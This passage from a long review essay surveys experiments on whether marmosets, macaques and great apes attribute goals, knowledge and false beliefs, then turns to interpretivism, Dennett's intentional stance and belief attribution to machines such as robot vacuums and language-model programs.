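In the second part of the study, Dureux and colleagues used fMRI to scan six marmosets and ten people. In both species, the mentalising films produced more activity than the random films across much of the brain, including parts of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes. Researchers associate several of these areas with theory of mind in humans.

Dureux and colleagues left the goal-directed films out of the scans to keep the sessions short, since animals and people find it hard to stay alert through long ones. They reasoned that these films lie between the other two kinds, and earlier scanning studies had often left them out too. But without the goal-directed films, the scans cannot separate goal attribution from mentalising. A marmoset that saw one triangle pushing another, and attributed no thoughts or feelings to either, could show the same difference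 in brain activity between mentalising and random films.

Marmosets might show this difference without seeing a goal. The difference began in the areas where the brain first processes what the eyes see, so some of it probably reflects how the films look. It also appeared in the primary motor cortex, which the same laboratory had found to be active when marmosets observe social interactions, and this points to interaction as much as to mental states. Dureux and colleagues warn that a response to social cues does not imply that marmosets attribute mental states as people do.

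Macaque brains seem not to distinguish the films even to this extent. *Social prediction modulates activity of macaque superior temporal cortex* (Roumazeilles, Schurz and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 14 rhesus macaques first watched clips of other macaques. A region in the middle of the superior temporal sulcus was more active when a fight suddenly interrupted grooming or playing than when the grooming or playing continued. It did not respond in this way to scrambled versions of the clips or to surprising events involving objects. Activity in the same region did not differ between films of triangles interacting and films of triangles moving at random. Both kinds of film activated visual areas, so the monkeys were evidently looking at them.

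This comparison is more informative than the triangle films alone because it shows that the region responds to the course of a social encounter when the participants are visibly monkeys. Roumazeilles and colleagues found that the region is more closely connected to face-processing areas in macaques than its likely counterpart is in humans. They suggest that macaques may therefore depend more on seeing actual faces and bodies. Dureux and colleagues instead explain the contrast between the two monkey species by proposing that shared childcare made both marmosets and humans more sensitive to abstract social cues. Two small studies from different laboratories are weak evidence for a conclusion about evolution.

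### Monkeys trained to pick out a chase

Training is one way to get around the animals' lack of interest. Atsumi and colleagues rewarded Japanese macaques with sweet potato for touching the screen when one dot chased another, and for not touching it when the dots moved at random. The monkeys learned slowly. Two needed 23 and 30 daily sessions of about 100 trials each, and a third needed 61.

The researchers then tested whether the monkeys had simply learned to touch the screen whenever the two dots followed similar paths, as they did in the chases. The two monkeys in this test responded only at chance when the paths matched perfectly, but more often than chance when the match was close but imperfect. People did the same, and perfectly synchronised dots do not look like a chase to us either.

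The dots in a chase also stay near each other. In the second test, all three monkeys saw new clips in which the dots stayed just as close together but each moved haphazardly. They responded to these clips less often than to chases, but more often than to random clips in which the dots were further apart. People treated the haphazard clips much like the random ones. The monkeys therefore relied partly on closeness.

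Atsumi and colleagues conclude that the monkeys perceived goals. Squirrel monkeys had earlier learned a similar discrimination. Schafroth and colleagues object that after thousands of rewarded trials a monkey may have learned what the correct clips look like, and the tests with new clips do not rule this out. In a chase, one dot keeps turning towards where the other has gone, and an animal could learn to recognise this pattern without expecting anything of the pursuer. A better test of goal attribution would put a wall with a gap between the dots and check whether the monkey expects the pursuer to go through the gap.

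### Hands, claws and virtual rivals

The results are clearer when the moving object looks like part of an animal. In *Great Apes Generate Goal-Based Action Predictions*, Kano and Call (2014) adapted Woodward's reaching experiment for 22 bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans. The apes watched films of a human hand repeatedly reaching for one of two objects. The objects then switched places, and the hand stopped halfway between them. The apes looked ahead to the object the hand had taken before, in its new position. They predicted the action from the goal rather than the path, which infants failed to do in Ganglmayer and colleagues' experiments. The apes made no prediction when a mechanical claw made the same movements.

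Schafroth and colleagues describe two studies in which marmosets looked longer when another marmoset, or a robot resembling one, acted against its apparent goal, but not when a black box did so. In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, macaques looked slightly longer when a person reached for a new object than when she reached for her usual one (2.99 against 2.79 seconds). The difference was reliable only after the researchers controlled for how interesting the monkeys found the objects.

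The apes in Kano and Call's study had seen human hands take things throughout their lives but had rarely or never seen a claw. They may therefore have learned what hands do without having any general way of recognising agents. It was also unclear whether the claw moved itself, because its arm extended beyond the edge of the picture, where something could have been driving it.

Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, dealt with both problems by using unfamiliar, fully visible figures. Six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo used a touchscreen to walk through a virtual world and received real fruit if they caught a virtual pig or boar. They competed with four figures: a capuchin monkey, a rhesus monkey, a blue cube and a red pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape moved, and the other two stayed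 still.

In an earlier experiment, the same chimpanzees had lost virtual prey to an animated elephant and gorilla. They had spat, called out and banged on the rival's image, though they had lost many other virtual games without doing so. The new study therefore tested whether such outbursts depended on how the rival looked or on whether it moved by itself.

In half the trials the chimpanzee could not win. A moving rival started nearer the prey and reached it after about five seconds. A stationary rival stood beside the prey, which fell over and disappeared after about the same time. In the other trials the rival ignored the prey or walked away from it, and the chimpanzee could collect its fruit. Each chimpanzee lost 240 times, and the researchers recorded whether it directed any emotional response at the rival. A blow on the screen counted only if it landed within three centimetres of the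 rival's image. Banging was the most common response, occurring in 84 per cent of the trials with any response.

The chimpanzees responded significantly more often to the monkeys than to the shapes (p = 0.004). If looks made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. The difference was also significant for five of the six chimpanzees individually, and nearly so for the sixth. Whether the rival moved had no significant effect overall (p = 0.06), though it had a significant effect on two of the chimpanzees.

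Frustration at losing cannot explain this by itself, because the chimpanzees lost just as often to the shapes. Three of the six responded in the first session, when they had had little chance to associate the monkeys' images with losing. In trials that they could win, the chimpanzees responded to the monkeys 24 times and to the shapes twice. Sometimes a chimpanzee went over to bang on a monkey's image before collecting the prey, which delayed its own reward.

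But all six had already lost food to an animated elephant and gorilla in the previous experiment, and the paper mentions no earlier contest with a cube or a pyramid. Part of the effect could therefore come from what they had learned about animal-shaped rivals, even though the individual monkeys were new to them.

A p-value of 0.06 for the effect of movement does not show that movement makes no difference, and Rapport Munro and colleagues call for further study. However, trials with a moving rival continued for about 25 seconds after the prey fell, compared with 15 seconds when the rival was stationary. This gave the chimpanzees more time to respond to moving rivals, so the true effect of movement may be even smaller than the recorded one.

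The monkeys and shapes also differed in how they moved. The monkeys walked, and even the stationary ones bobbed their heads, while the shapes slid along stiffly. Human infants are more likely to see an agent in something that moves like a living body. A cube also has no front, and Torabian and Grossman describe experiments in which people were less likely to see a shape as alive if it changed direction without turning to face the new way. The chimpanzees' indifference to the cube might therefore reflect its movement as well as its lack of a face and limbs.

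Most importantly, the experiment measured emotion, not prediction. Rapport Munro and colleagues use "agent" in Leslie's full sense, for something with goals and mental states. Banging on a picture of a monkey does not show that the chimpanzee attributes either to it. The stationary monkey only stood beside prey that fell over, and a chimpanzee might threaten anything that looks like an animal near its food. The result is good evidence that these six chimpanzees treat animal-like figures differently from shapes, but it does not show what they expect such figures to do.

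### Missing the goal or missing the agent

An animal might fail to see a chase between triangles because it has no grasp of goals, or because it understands goals but does not regard a triangle as the kind of thing that has them. The experiments with hands and robots favour the second explanation, because an animal that could not attribute goals should have failed with the hand as well as the claw, and with the robot as well as the box. Similarly, in a control for a false-belief test, apes anticipated what a person would do but not what coloured shapes would do.

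Whether apes and monkeys have to see a body before they attribute a goal matters for Csibra and Gergely's theory, because human infants seem able to find a goal in an efficient action without first recognising an agent. If apes and monkeys do have to see a body first, their goal attribution is narrower than ours, even if it works the same way once it starts. Csibra and Gergely expect other primates to look for goals less often, perhaps only when something valuable is at stake. But the chimpanzees in Leipzig responded less to the shapes even though the prey meant fruit for them.

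The main evidence that an ape can attribute a goal to a plain shape comes from Uller's study of infant chimpanzees. Its result is compatible with the one from Leipzig, because Uller's block cleared a wall while the Leipzig cube only slid along a fixed straight line. Nothing showed that the cube would have changed course if something had blocked it, and people do not treat self-propelled movement alone as a sign of agency either. Rapport Munro and colleagues propose testing chimpanzees with a featureless box that detours around an obstacle when there is one and otherwise goes straight. Recording where the chimpanzees looked before the box set off could show whether they predict its path. Apes that did so would be attributing a goal to a shape without eyes or limbs.

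The Frith-Happé films are a poor test of whether other species attribute mental states. Schafroth and colleagues point out that human-like mockery and seduction are not part of monkeys' social lives. A macaque that fails to recognise mocking may be unfamiliar with it rather than unable to attribute mental states. Even among humans, non-autistic viewers in Britain had more trouble with triangles that autistic people had moved, and the way macaques move presumably differs from a human animator's far more than one person's movement differs from another's. Chasing is much closer to a macaque's experience, so if macaques respond differently to the goal-directed and mentalising films, the reason could as easily be familiarity as a difference between understanding goals and understanding minds.

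Schafroth and colleagues recommend animations based on how macaques actually behave. Researchers could, for example, make two triangles follow the recorded paths of a low-ranking monkey and a dominant one near food. In one film, the low-ranking triangle would race the other to the food. In the second, it would wait until the dominant triangle had turned away. A viewer could make sense of the first film by recognizing only what each triangle is after, but would also have to keep track of what the dominant triangle can see to make sense of the second.

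## What apes grasp of others' aims, knowledge and beliefs

An ape that sees no goal or mental state in a moving triangle may still understand people and other apes, so most researchers test apes with live partners, rivals or films of human actors. In the experiment that introduced the phrase "theory of mind", Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a person with a problem. The person could not reach some bananas, was locked in a cage, or was shivering because a heater did not work, among other problems. Sarah then received several photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a stick for the bananas, a key for the cage or a lit wick for the heater. She consistently chose the right one. Premack and Woodruff explained her choices by supposing that she recognised a problem, understood the actor's purpose and chose something that fitted it.

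At most, this shows that Sarah attributed a goal. The person in the films was not mistaken about anything. The cage was locked and a key would open it, so Sarah could choose the key using only the person's goal and the actual situation. She may not have attributed even a goal, because a chimpanzee that has watched people unlock doors could match keys with locks from habit.

Dennett addressed both weaknesses in his commentary on the paper. He suggested a false-belief test. He also argued that the test must be new to the animal, as Tauzin (2025) recalls in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*. In a familiar situation, an animal can simply repeat what earned it a reward before.

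### Goals and behaviour rules

In 2004 Call, Hare and colleagues reported in *'Unwilling' versus 'unable'* that chimpanzees react differently to a person who will not give them food and a person who cannot. Without any training, they produced more behaviours and left the testing station sooner when the person was unwilling. To distinguish the two cases, the chimpanzees needed only to attribute a goal, by noticing whether the person's actions were directed at handing over the food, even though "unwilling" describes a state of mind.

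Chimpanzees may respond differently to someone who withholds a grape and someone who fumbles with it without understanding either person's aim. The two people move differently, and chimpanzees may have learned what usually follows each kind of movement. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raise this objection to research on ape minds in general. They think chimpanzees form "behavioural abstractions", general categories of behaviour that help them predict what others will do without any idea of what others think or feel. On their "reinterpretation hypothesis", the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees already had this ability, and humans later evolved a second system, alongside the old one, for interpreting the same behaviour in terms of mental states.

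The objection is hard to answer because an ape can learn about another's mind only from behaviour and circumstances. Any evidence that might lead it to attribute a mental state could also trigger a rule about what happens next. But the objection is a bigger problem for claims about knowledge and belief than for claims about goals in the thin sense. An animal that groups many different movements because they all lead to the same food is already close to attributing a goal.

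### What a rival has seen

Researchers have used competition for food to test whether chimpanzees keep track of what others see. In an experiment by Brian Hare and colleagues, published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one entered a room from different sides. Both could see one piece of food, but a screen hid a second piece from the dominant. The low-ranking chimpanzees went for the hidden piece. Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2025), in *Do chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) attribute preferences to virtual competitors?*, report that a first attempt to replicate the result failed. Juliane Bräuer and colleagues later succeeded, and blamed the failure on low statistical power and problems with the method.

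A chimpanzee that attributed only a goal to the dominant would expect it to want both pieces of food, and so would have no reason to prefer the hidden one. The result therefore seems to require some grasp of what the dominant can see. But the chimpanzee might instead rely on a rule, such as that dominants take food when nothing is between them and it. Hare's and Bräuer's teams both included controls meant to rule out explanations based on others' behaviour, but these did not satisfy critics.

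Heyes, a psychologist who doubts much of this research, proposed a better test in 1998. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles, finds that it can see through only one pair, and then meets someone wearing one of them. It has never seen anyone behave in either pair, so it can't have learned a rule about what their wearers do. Kano, Krupenye and colleagues describe chimpanzees' results on versions of this test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. The chimpanzees did not beg more from a person wearing a see-through visor or mask than from a person wearing an opaque one, nor did they follow that person's gaze more. But when they competed with someone for food, they tried to steal it from behind an opaque screen rather than from behind one that looked the same but that they had earlier seen through. They had apparently applied their own experience of the screens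 to the competitor.

Chimpanzees also take account of what a competitor has recently seen. They are more likely to go for food if a dominant chimpanzee did not see where it was hidden, even when nothing blocks the dominant's view now. Researchers usually describe this as understanding knowledge and ignorance, but Alia Martin and Laurie Santos argued in 2016 that the behavior requires less. On their account, an ape may represent a relation of awareness between the dominant and any food it has seen, and avoid that food. The ape represents no such relation for food the dominant has not seen, and does not need to represent the dominant as ignorant of it.

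### What a rival likes

A preference lasts longer than a single goal. To use one, an ape has to remember what an individual chose before and apply it to a new choice. In an experiment by Johanna Eckert and colleagues, chimpanzees watched two people who favoured different foods. The chimpanzees later expected each person to choose the food they favoured, except when the person could not see the options, and used this expectation to decide which person to take food from. In another experiment, by David Buttelmann and colleagues, chimpanzees used a person's facial expressions to work out which of two boxes he had eaten from, then searched the other box.

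Juliane Kaminski and colleagues found that chimpanzees and the other great apes they tested did not adjust their choices to a competitor's food preference. A human competitor secretly took one of two foods before the ape chose. When both liked the same food, that food had probably gone, so the ape should have chosen the other one, but the apes failed to do so. They may not have understood the competitor's preference, or they may have been unable to resist choosing the food they liked.

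Rapport Munro and colleagues avoided that temptation by making both options equally rewarding. In their experiment, chimpanzees banged on the images of two animated competitors, an elephant and a gorilla. The gorilla chased virtual dogs and ignored rabbits, and the elephant did the reverse. After nine training sessions of 24 trials each, six chimpanzees had to choose between a dog and a rabbit with one of the competitors present. If they chose the competitor's favourite, the competitor always got there first. In control trials, they chose between a chicken and an antelope before they had seen which of these each competitor liked.

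The six chimpanzees chose at chance in both kinds of trial. Each favoured prey on one side of the screen, whichever competitor was there. That habit still got them food half the time, so they may have had little reason to do better.

This failure does not by itself show that chimpanzees cannot attribute preferences, because something else about the task was probably too hard for them. In the first experiment, the researchers had balanced the rewards so that the chimpanzees could not succeed by associating certain pairs of animals with losing. They suspected that this had made the task too confusing, so in a second experiment with nine other chimpanzees they let the rewards differ between the pairs. Even a chimpanzee with no idea of preferences could now learn to avoid the boar (which had replaced the dog) when the gorilla was there. These chimpanzees failed too, although that simple association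 would have been enough. Rapport Munro and colleagues also cite evidence that competition itself makes such choices harder. Chimpanzees who had watched others work a puzzle box immediately picked the more skilful one as a partner, but needed experience before they picked the less skilful one as an opponent.

### Where the actor thinks the object is

Josep Call and Michael Tomasello had once concluded that chimpanzees predict behaviour from experience and do not understand the goals, perceptions or knowledge behind it. In a review thirty years after Premack and Woodruff's paper, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees do understand all three, but still thought that they do not understand false beliefs. In several experiments, apes choosing food had failed to take account of what someone wrongly believed.

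*Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) used anticipatory looking instead. The researchers adapted the 2007 test of two-year-olds that other laboratories have found hard to replicate. To hold the apes' attention, they filmed a feud between a man and someone in a King Kong costume. In one film, King Kong hid in one of two haystacks and the man came looking for him. In the other, King Kong stole a stone from the man and hid it in one of two boxes.

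Before the test, the apes saw the man search each hiding place once when he knew where to look. In the test film, King Kong or the stone went first to one place and then to the other. The man saw the second move in one version and missed it in the other. In both versions, King Kong or the stone then disappeared from the scene before the man came back. He approached the middle, and for four and a half seconds an eye-tracker recorded where the apes looked. The film ended without showing which place he searched.

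| | Man saw the second move | Man missed the second move |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of looking at the first hiding place | Wrong | Right |
| A habit of looking at the last hiding place | Right | Wrong |
| Predicting from where the man last saw the object | Right | Right |
| Apes whose first look was right, haystacks | 10 of 14 | 10 of 16 |
| Apes whose first look was right, boxes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 12 |

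Forty apes watched the haystack film. Of the 30 that looked at either haystack, 20 looked first at the one where the man should have believed the object was. If the apes had been guessing, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten. The result was stronger for the boxes, where 17 of 22 apes looked first at the one matching the man's expected belief. Across the 29 apes that saw both films, the tendency to look first at the place matching that belief was clearly reliable (p = 0.001). Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans did not differ.

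Removing the object made both places wrong, so an ape that merely thought the man was ignorant, and would therefore look in the wrong place, had no reason to choose either side. Infants in two-box tests can sometimes succeed by expecting an ignorant person to look in the wrong place. But removing the object also made the test easier than the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must resist pointing to the marble's real location, because the apes did not have to ignore an object that was still in one of the boxes.

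Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that a rule could still explain the result. If apes expect a person to search for something where that person last saw it, they will look at the right place in both films. A child could pass the Sally-Anne test using the same rule. The researchers reply that the scenes were new to the apes, who had presumably never watched a man attack a haystack with an ape-like figure inside it, and that nobody had shown them how a mistaken person behaves. This makes it less likely that the apes had learned a rule specific to these scenes, but a general rule about where people search would still apply to new scenes.

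### A green shirt and a see-through barrier

In *Apes Submentalise*, Heyes proposed an explanation that also does without rules about people. The man in the box film wore a bright green shirt. When he returned, the colour could have reminded the apes of where the stone had been when they last saw green. They would then look at the correct box even if they did not expect him to do anything. Heyes calls this "submentalising": predicting behaviour through general processes of attention, learning and memory that work for objects as well as agents. She suggested replacing the man and King Kong with coloured shapes to see whether the apes still looked at the same box.

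Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017), in *A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*, ran that control with 43 apes, using a green semicircle for the man and a grey triangle for King Kong. The apes followed the events closely, but only 22 of them looked at either box when the semicircle came back, and 14 of those looked first at the box where the stone had been when the semicircle left. As a group, the apes did not look at that box significantly more than at the other.

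This is weaker evidence against Heyes than it seems. Fourteen out of 22 is not significantly different from an even split, but it is not significantly different from the original 17 out of 22 either. The better evidence is that fewer apes looked at either box (51 per cent, compared with 73 per cent) and that they looked at the two boxes for almost equal time. Kano and Call's earlier finding that apes predict where a hand will go but not where a claw will go also counts against an explanation that does not distinguish agents from objects.

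Kano and colleagues then combined the false-belief film with Heyes's own goggles test. An experimenter showed 47 apes a barrier covered in white cloth, and held food and objects beside and behind it for about five minutes. For 23 of the apes, the cloth was opaque. For the other 24, it was a mesh that looked the same from a distance but that they could see through at close range. The next day, all the apes watched the same film. The man saw King Kong hide an object in one box, then went behind a barrier like this one. King Kong moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came out and reached between the boxes.

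Apes that had found the barrier opaque should think that the man missed all this and expect him to try the first box. Apes that had seen through it should think that he knows the object has gone, and have no expectation about where he will reach. As predicted, apes with the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box than at the second, while those with the see-through barrier did not. The difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.033).

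The usual rule about where people last saw things cannot explain this on its own, because both groups saw the same man do the same things. An ape would also have to know whether he could see through the cloth, and it could have learned that only from its own experience. Kano and colleagues accept that the ape may have learned only that the barrier blocks a line of sight, without thinking of seeing as a state of mind. They cite as evidence against this reading a 2018 experiment by Robert Lurz and colleagues that used mirrors to separate seeing from gaze direction.

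Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, however, and their first looks, the main measure in 2016, did not differ between the groups. Kano and colleagues argue that total looking time is less sensitive to noise, and it has given more consistent results in people. Still, the result depends on one of two measures and on 13 apes in the opaque group. Kano and colleagues chose the version in which the man misses both moves because attempts to repeat the 2007 test with people have mostly failed in that version and succeeded in the other. Oddly, the method works better with apes than with the human infants psychologists devised it for, and nobody knows why.

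### Helping someone open the wrong box

Looking tests do not show whether apes can use what they understand about a person when dealing with that person. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017), Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues gave 34 apes the helping test used with infants. An assistant moved a man's object from one box to another and locked both, either while he watched or while he was out of the room. The man then pulled at the empty box, and the ape could unlock either box for him.

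As with Nora and the chocolate, what the man probably wants depends on what he believes. The apes behaved differently depending on what he had seen. When he had a false belief, and so probably wanted the object, they unlocked the box that held it more often than expected by chance. The assistant gave them a grape whichever box they unlocked, so they could not have learned which box to unlock from the rewards in the test.

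A second experiment repeated the false-belief result and added a condition in which the man did not know where the object was but had no false belief about it. Buttelmann and colleagues found that the apes then chose between the boxes at chance, so it is unlikely that they simply fetch the object for anyone who is ignorant of its location. But the apes' choices could also be explained by a rule that people look for things where they left them. Under that rule, a man who pulls at the box in which he left something probably wants that thing. The rule does not apply if he never left the object there, which would explain why the apes chose at chance in the added condition.

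The belief tests are also not fully independent of one another. Twenty of the 34 apes in the first helping experiment, and most of the apes in Kano and colleagues' study, also took part in the 2016 looking experiment, and Josep Call worked on all three. More independent evidence may come from 2022 work by Lurz and a different group of colleagues on whether chimpanzees simulate others' beliefs. Krupenye counts it among the positive results.

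### Pointing for an ignorant partner

Catherine Crockford and colleagues reported in 2012 that some wild chimpanzees give more alarm calls about a snake when nearby group members have not noticed it. This could mean that the callers recognize when others don't know about the snake, but they may have been responding to how the others behaved, or may have been more excited. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, tested under controlled conditions whether bonobos recognize when a partner doesn't know something.

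Three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, each sat opposite a man at a table with three upturned cups. A second experimenter hid food under one cup while the bonobo watched, and the bonobo got the food if the man found it. A barrier stood between the man and the cups during the hiding. In half of the test trials it had a window through which he watched, and in the other half it was solid. The second experimenter then removed the barrier, and for ten seconds the man looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. He did this whether or not he knew, so his behaviour did not show the bonobo which was the case.

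Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. They pointed more often and sooner when the man had not seen the food being hidden. The odds of pointing when he knew were 0.29 times the odds when he did not, so a bonobo that pointed in 80 per cent of trials with an ignorant partner, for example, would point in about 54 per cent with a knowledgeable one. When they pointed, they usually chose the correct cup. Nyota also pointed more for an ignorant man than when nobody was there, so the gesture was not just a reach for the food.

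The study tested only three bonobos, so its result is weak evidence about bonobos in general. Crockford told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect, and called the study a valuable contribution.

Tauzin argues that reward learning could explain all of these results. Before the test, each bonobo had 48 practice trials in which the man saw the food hidden and always revealed it, so there was no need to point. The test trials in which he watched through the window were much like these, and the bonobos may have behaved as they had in practice. When he had not watched, he found the food only about a third of the time unless they pointed, so pointing made them more likely to get it. Tauzin adds that he and his colleagues had tested more apes without giving them practice. Those apes could adjust how they pointed, but did not do so to inform an ignorant partner.

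Townrow and Krupenye reported no evidence of learning in their data. This counts against the idea that the bonobos gradually discovered during the test that pointing got them food when the barrier was solid. It does not rule out that they already had a habit of pointing for food unless they had seen a person watch someone hide it. Townrow and Krupenye explain the earlier negative result by suggesting that in most pointing experiments the person already knows where the food is, and the ape only has to point clearly. Their own apes first needed to learn that an informed partner would help. This is a reasonable defence of the training, but the training also leaves the study open to Tauzin's objection. A further test could separate the two explanations by using a barrier that looks solid from where the bonobos sit but that they know from experience to be see-through.

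Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence the man but doubt that they represented him as ignorant. They imagine a prisoner who sees a stranger walk past the window. The prisoner has no idea what the stranger knows, but bangs on the glass and points to the key anyway. A bonobo might likewise point because it has no expectation about what the man will do. An observer who attributes ignorance to someone, by contrast, expects him to look for information and would be surprised if he found a reward on his first try among 50 hiding places.

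In *Reply to Royka and Santos*, Townrow and Krupenye concede that their experiment alone cannot exclude this alternative. They prefer their own reading because other experiments suggest that apes track others' beliefs, and they endorse the proposed tests. The concession matters because theirs was the first controlled study designed to test whether apes represent ignorance rather than just notice knowledge.

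### Knowledge without belief

One popular view is that apes attribute goals and knowledge but not beliefs, as theories that put knowledge first would predict. For about a decade, the evidence from apes fitted this view well. Monkeys showed a similar pattern in looking tests, succeeding when the agent was right and failing when the agent was wrong. However, Hayashi and colleagues reported in 2020 that macaques too make anticipatory looks that match others' false beliefs.

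If this view were correct, apes would still not be a case of goal attribution without mentalising, because knowledge is a mental state. The division would fall within mentalising, as it seems to for autistic children who understand desires better than beliefs. The food-competition results, especially the one with the two screens, are evidence that apes attribute more than goals, whether or not they understand beliefs.

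The newer tests make the second half of the view doubtful but don't refute it, because the apes' success depends on the kind of test. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023), a review, divides false-belief tests into classic ones, non-verbal ones that require an action, and "implicit" ones that measure only gaze. Apes have done best when they only had to watch, and Krupenye and colleagues say their results may show an implicit understanding of belief. Tomasello has suggested that apes follow what others have experienced without comparing it with what they themselves know. If so, an ape could predict where the mistaken man will search but fail when choosing food requires it to compare his view with the facts.

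The helping and pointing experiments are hard to reconcile with this suggestion. To help the man, an ape has to use both what the man saw and where the object really is. Townrow and Krupenye make a similar point about the bonobos, who pointed to the correct cup more often for someone who had not seen where the food was. But if Royka and Santos are right, the bonobos used only their own knowledge of the food's location. A later study, described in National Geographic's *Can bonobos use their imagination?*, suggests that bonobos can imagine pretend objects, which is some evidence that apes can hold in mind a situation that is not real. To attribute a belief, though, an ape must also connect the unreal situation with someone else and expect that person to act as if it were real.

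All the positive belief results so far fit Butterfill and Apperly's idea of registration, on which an ape tracks where someone last encountered an object without representing what he thinks. Kano and colleagues agree that the way to find out whether apes do more than this is to test beliefs about what an object is. Suppose a toy is red on one side and blue on the other, and a man who wants red toys sees its red side as it goes into the left-hand box. The toy then moves to the right-hand box with only its blue side facing him, but the ape sees it turn and can tell that it is the same toy. The man should search on the left, because he thinks the red toy never moved. An ape that tracks registrations would look to the right, where the man last encountered the toy, and only an ape that takes account of how the toy looked to him would look to the left.

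## What the findings mean for the intentional stance and for artificial minds

Nobody thinks the triangles in the Frith-Happé films really have goals. An animator set their paths in advance, so the red triangle would slide straight through a wall added in front of it. Yet most viewers see it chasing or coaxing the blue one. Explaining how observers attribute minds is therefore different from explaining what makes an attribution true, and the experiments with infants, autistic people and apes are about the first.

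Interpretivism is a theory of what makes the attributions true. As the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald describe it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), a system has beliefs, desires and intentions, roughly, if and only if supposing that it has them, and that it is rational, explains its behaviour well. Dennett and Donald Davidson are the view's best-known defenders. Interpretivism does not imply that the triangles have minds, because a good explanation should also let us predict what a system would do in other circumstances, and "it is chasing the blue one" wrongly implies that the red triangle would go round the wall.

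Other philosophers think that a belief is a particular kind of state inside the head, however anyone might interpret the behaviour. For them, the experiments reveal little about what beliefs are, just as studying how children learn to recognise water reveals little about its chemistry. An interpretivist cannot so neatly separate how people attribute minds from what minds are, because on this view a thing has a mind if a certain kind of interpretation works for it. If there are two kinds, one that mentions only goals and one that also mentions beliefs and desires, the interpretivist has to say which kind must work for a thing to have a mind.

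### Two ways of being interpretable

Dennett describes the intentional stance as a single step in which we attribute beliefs and desires together. If Csibra and Gergely are right about the teleological stance, an observer can interpret an action from its goal and the facts of the situation, without attributing beliefs or desires.

Two hypothetical robot vacuum cleaners return to a charging dock when their batteries run low. The beacon vacuum steers towards a radio signal from the dock, and the memory vacuum drives to wherever it last charged. They behave alike until someone moves the dock from the kitchen to the hall. The beacon vacuum then goes to the hall, as we would predict from its goal and the actual situation. The memory vacuum goes to the kitchen, and we would naturally say it thinks the dock is still there.

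By Dennett's standard, which counts even thermostats as having beliefs, both machines have beliefs. But we can predict what the beacon vacuum will do without mentioning beliefs. If an interpretivist says that this kind of prediction is enough, every system with a goal has beliefs. If it is not enough, the beacon vacuum and the thermostat no longer count as having beliefs, and being able to predict a system by treating it as an agent is no longer a test of whether it has them.

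It is uncertain how far real observers attribute goals without also attributing mental states. Infants who pass the barrier test might be attributing true beliefs, autistic people's extra difficulty with the mentalising films is small, and apes seem to keep track of what a rival has seen. The psychological findings suggest that the two kinds of attribution are distinct, but they don't establish that any group of observers lacks either one. The difference between the vacuums doesn't depend on these findings, because the vacuums behave differently regardless of how anyone sees them.

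### Replies on Dennett's behalf

One reply is that people who attribute only a goal are tacitly attributing true beliefs as well. Experiments with well-informed agents cannot refute this, and the beacon vacuum gives it some support. If we cover the vacuum's receiver with foil, it will wander, and an observer who relies on its goal and the dock's location will mispredict where it goes. She will do better if she supposes that it does not know where the dock is. Any machine that adjusts to its surroundings gets information through some channel that can fail, and an observer can ignore what the machine knows only while that channel works.

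But she can often avoid mentioning beliefs by attributing a different goal. If a heat-seeking missile flies towards a decoy flare, we can say that it mistook the flare for an engine, or that its goal was only to reach something hot, in which case it made no mistake. Similarly, perhaps the memory vacuum's goal is just to return to where it last charged.

An observer can equally keep the goal and invent beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that, within its mathematical framework, some set of beliefs will always fit what a system does. In effect, the system is taken to believe that it will fail in its goal unless it acts exactly as it does. The researchers doubt that such a belief would ever help much in explaining a real agent, and they think much more mathematics is needed to say when the intentional stance is worth taking.

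The reply about tacit beliefs is therefore too easy. We can attribute true beliefs to the beacon vacuum, but that is no reason to think it has any. We have a better reason to think an agent has a belief when that belief explains what the agent does in pursuit of several goals. Sally's belief that the marble is in the basket explains where she looks when she wants to play with it. It would also explain which container she guards when she wants to keep the marble from Anne, and what she says when a friend asks where it is. The memory vacuum uses its stored location for only one purpose, so calling the location a belief explains the vacuum's behavior about as well as making it part of the goal.

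Dennett could also reply that the stance comes in degrees, with no sharp line between thermostats and people. Murray Shanahan, who works on artificial intelligence, takes a similar view of programs built on language models. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he ranks these programs by sophistication and argues that the word "belief" needs fewer caveats when applied to the more sophisticated ones.

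Degrees help with borderline cases, but one scale may not be enough. A missile pursues one outcome persistently and has hardly anything we would call an opinion. A question-answering program may give consistent answers about thousands of subjects but pursue nothing beyond the next answer. It would be odd to ask which is closer to being a person. We would do better to ask separately how reliably a system brings about an outcome when circumstances change, and how far its behaviour depends on information that may be wrong. The two scales are not independent, though, because we can treat the program's answers as evidence of what it believes only if we assume that it is trying to answer truthfully, a point Bennett made about animals.

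Dennett's best defence is that his theory is about patterns in behaviour, not the psychology of observers. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes his thought experiment about Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days ahead by following particles, without needing to treat any broker as having beliefs. According to Dennett, they would still be missing something "perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that can be described only from the intentional stance. If minds consist in such patterns, the theory doesn't depend on whether an infant or a macaque can detect them.

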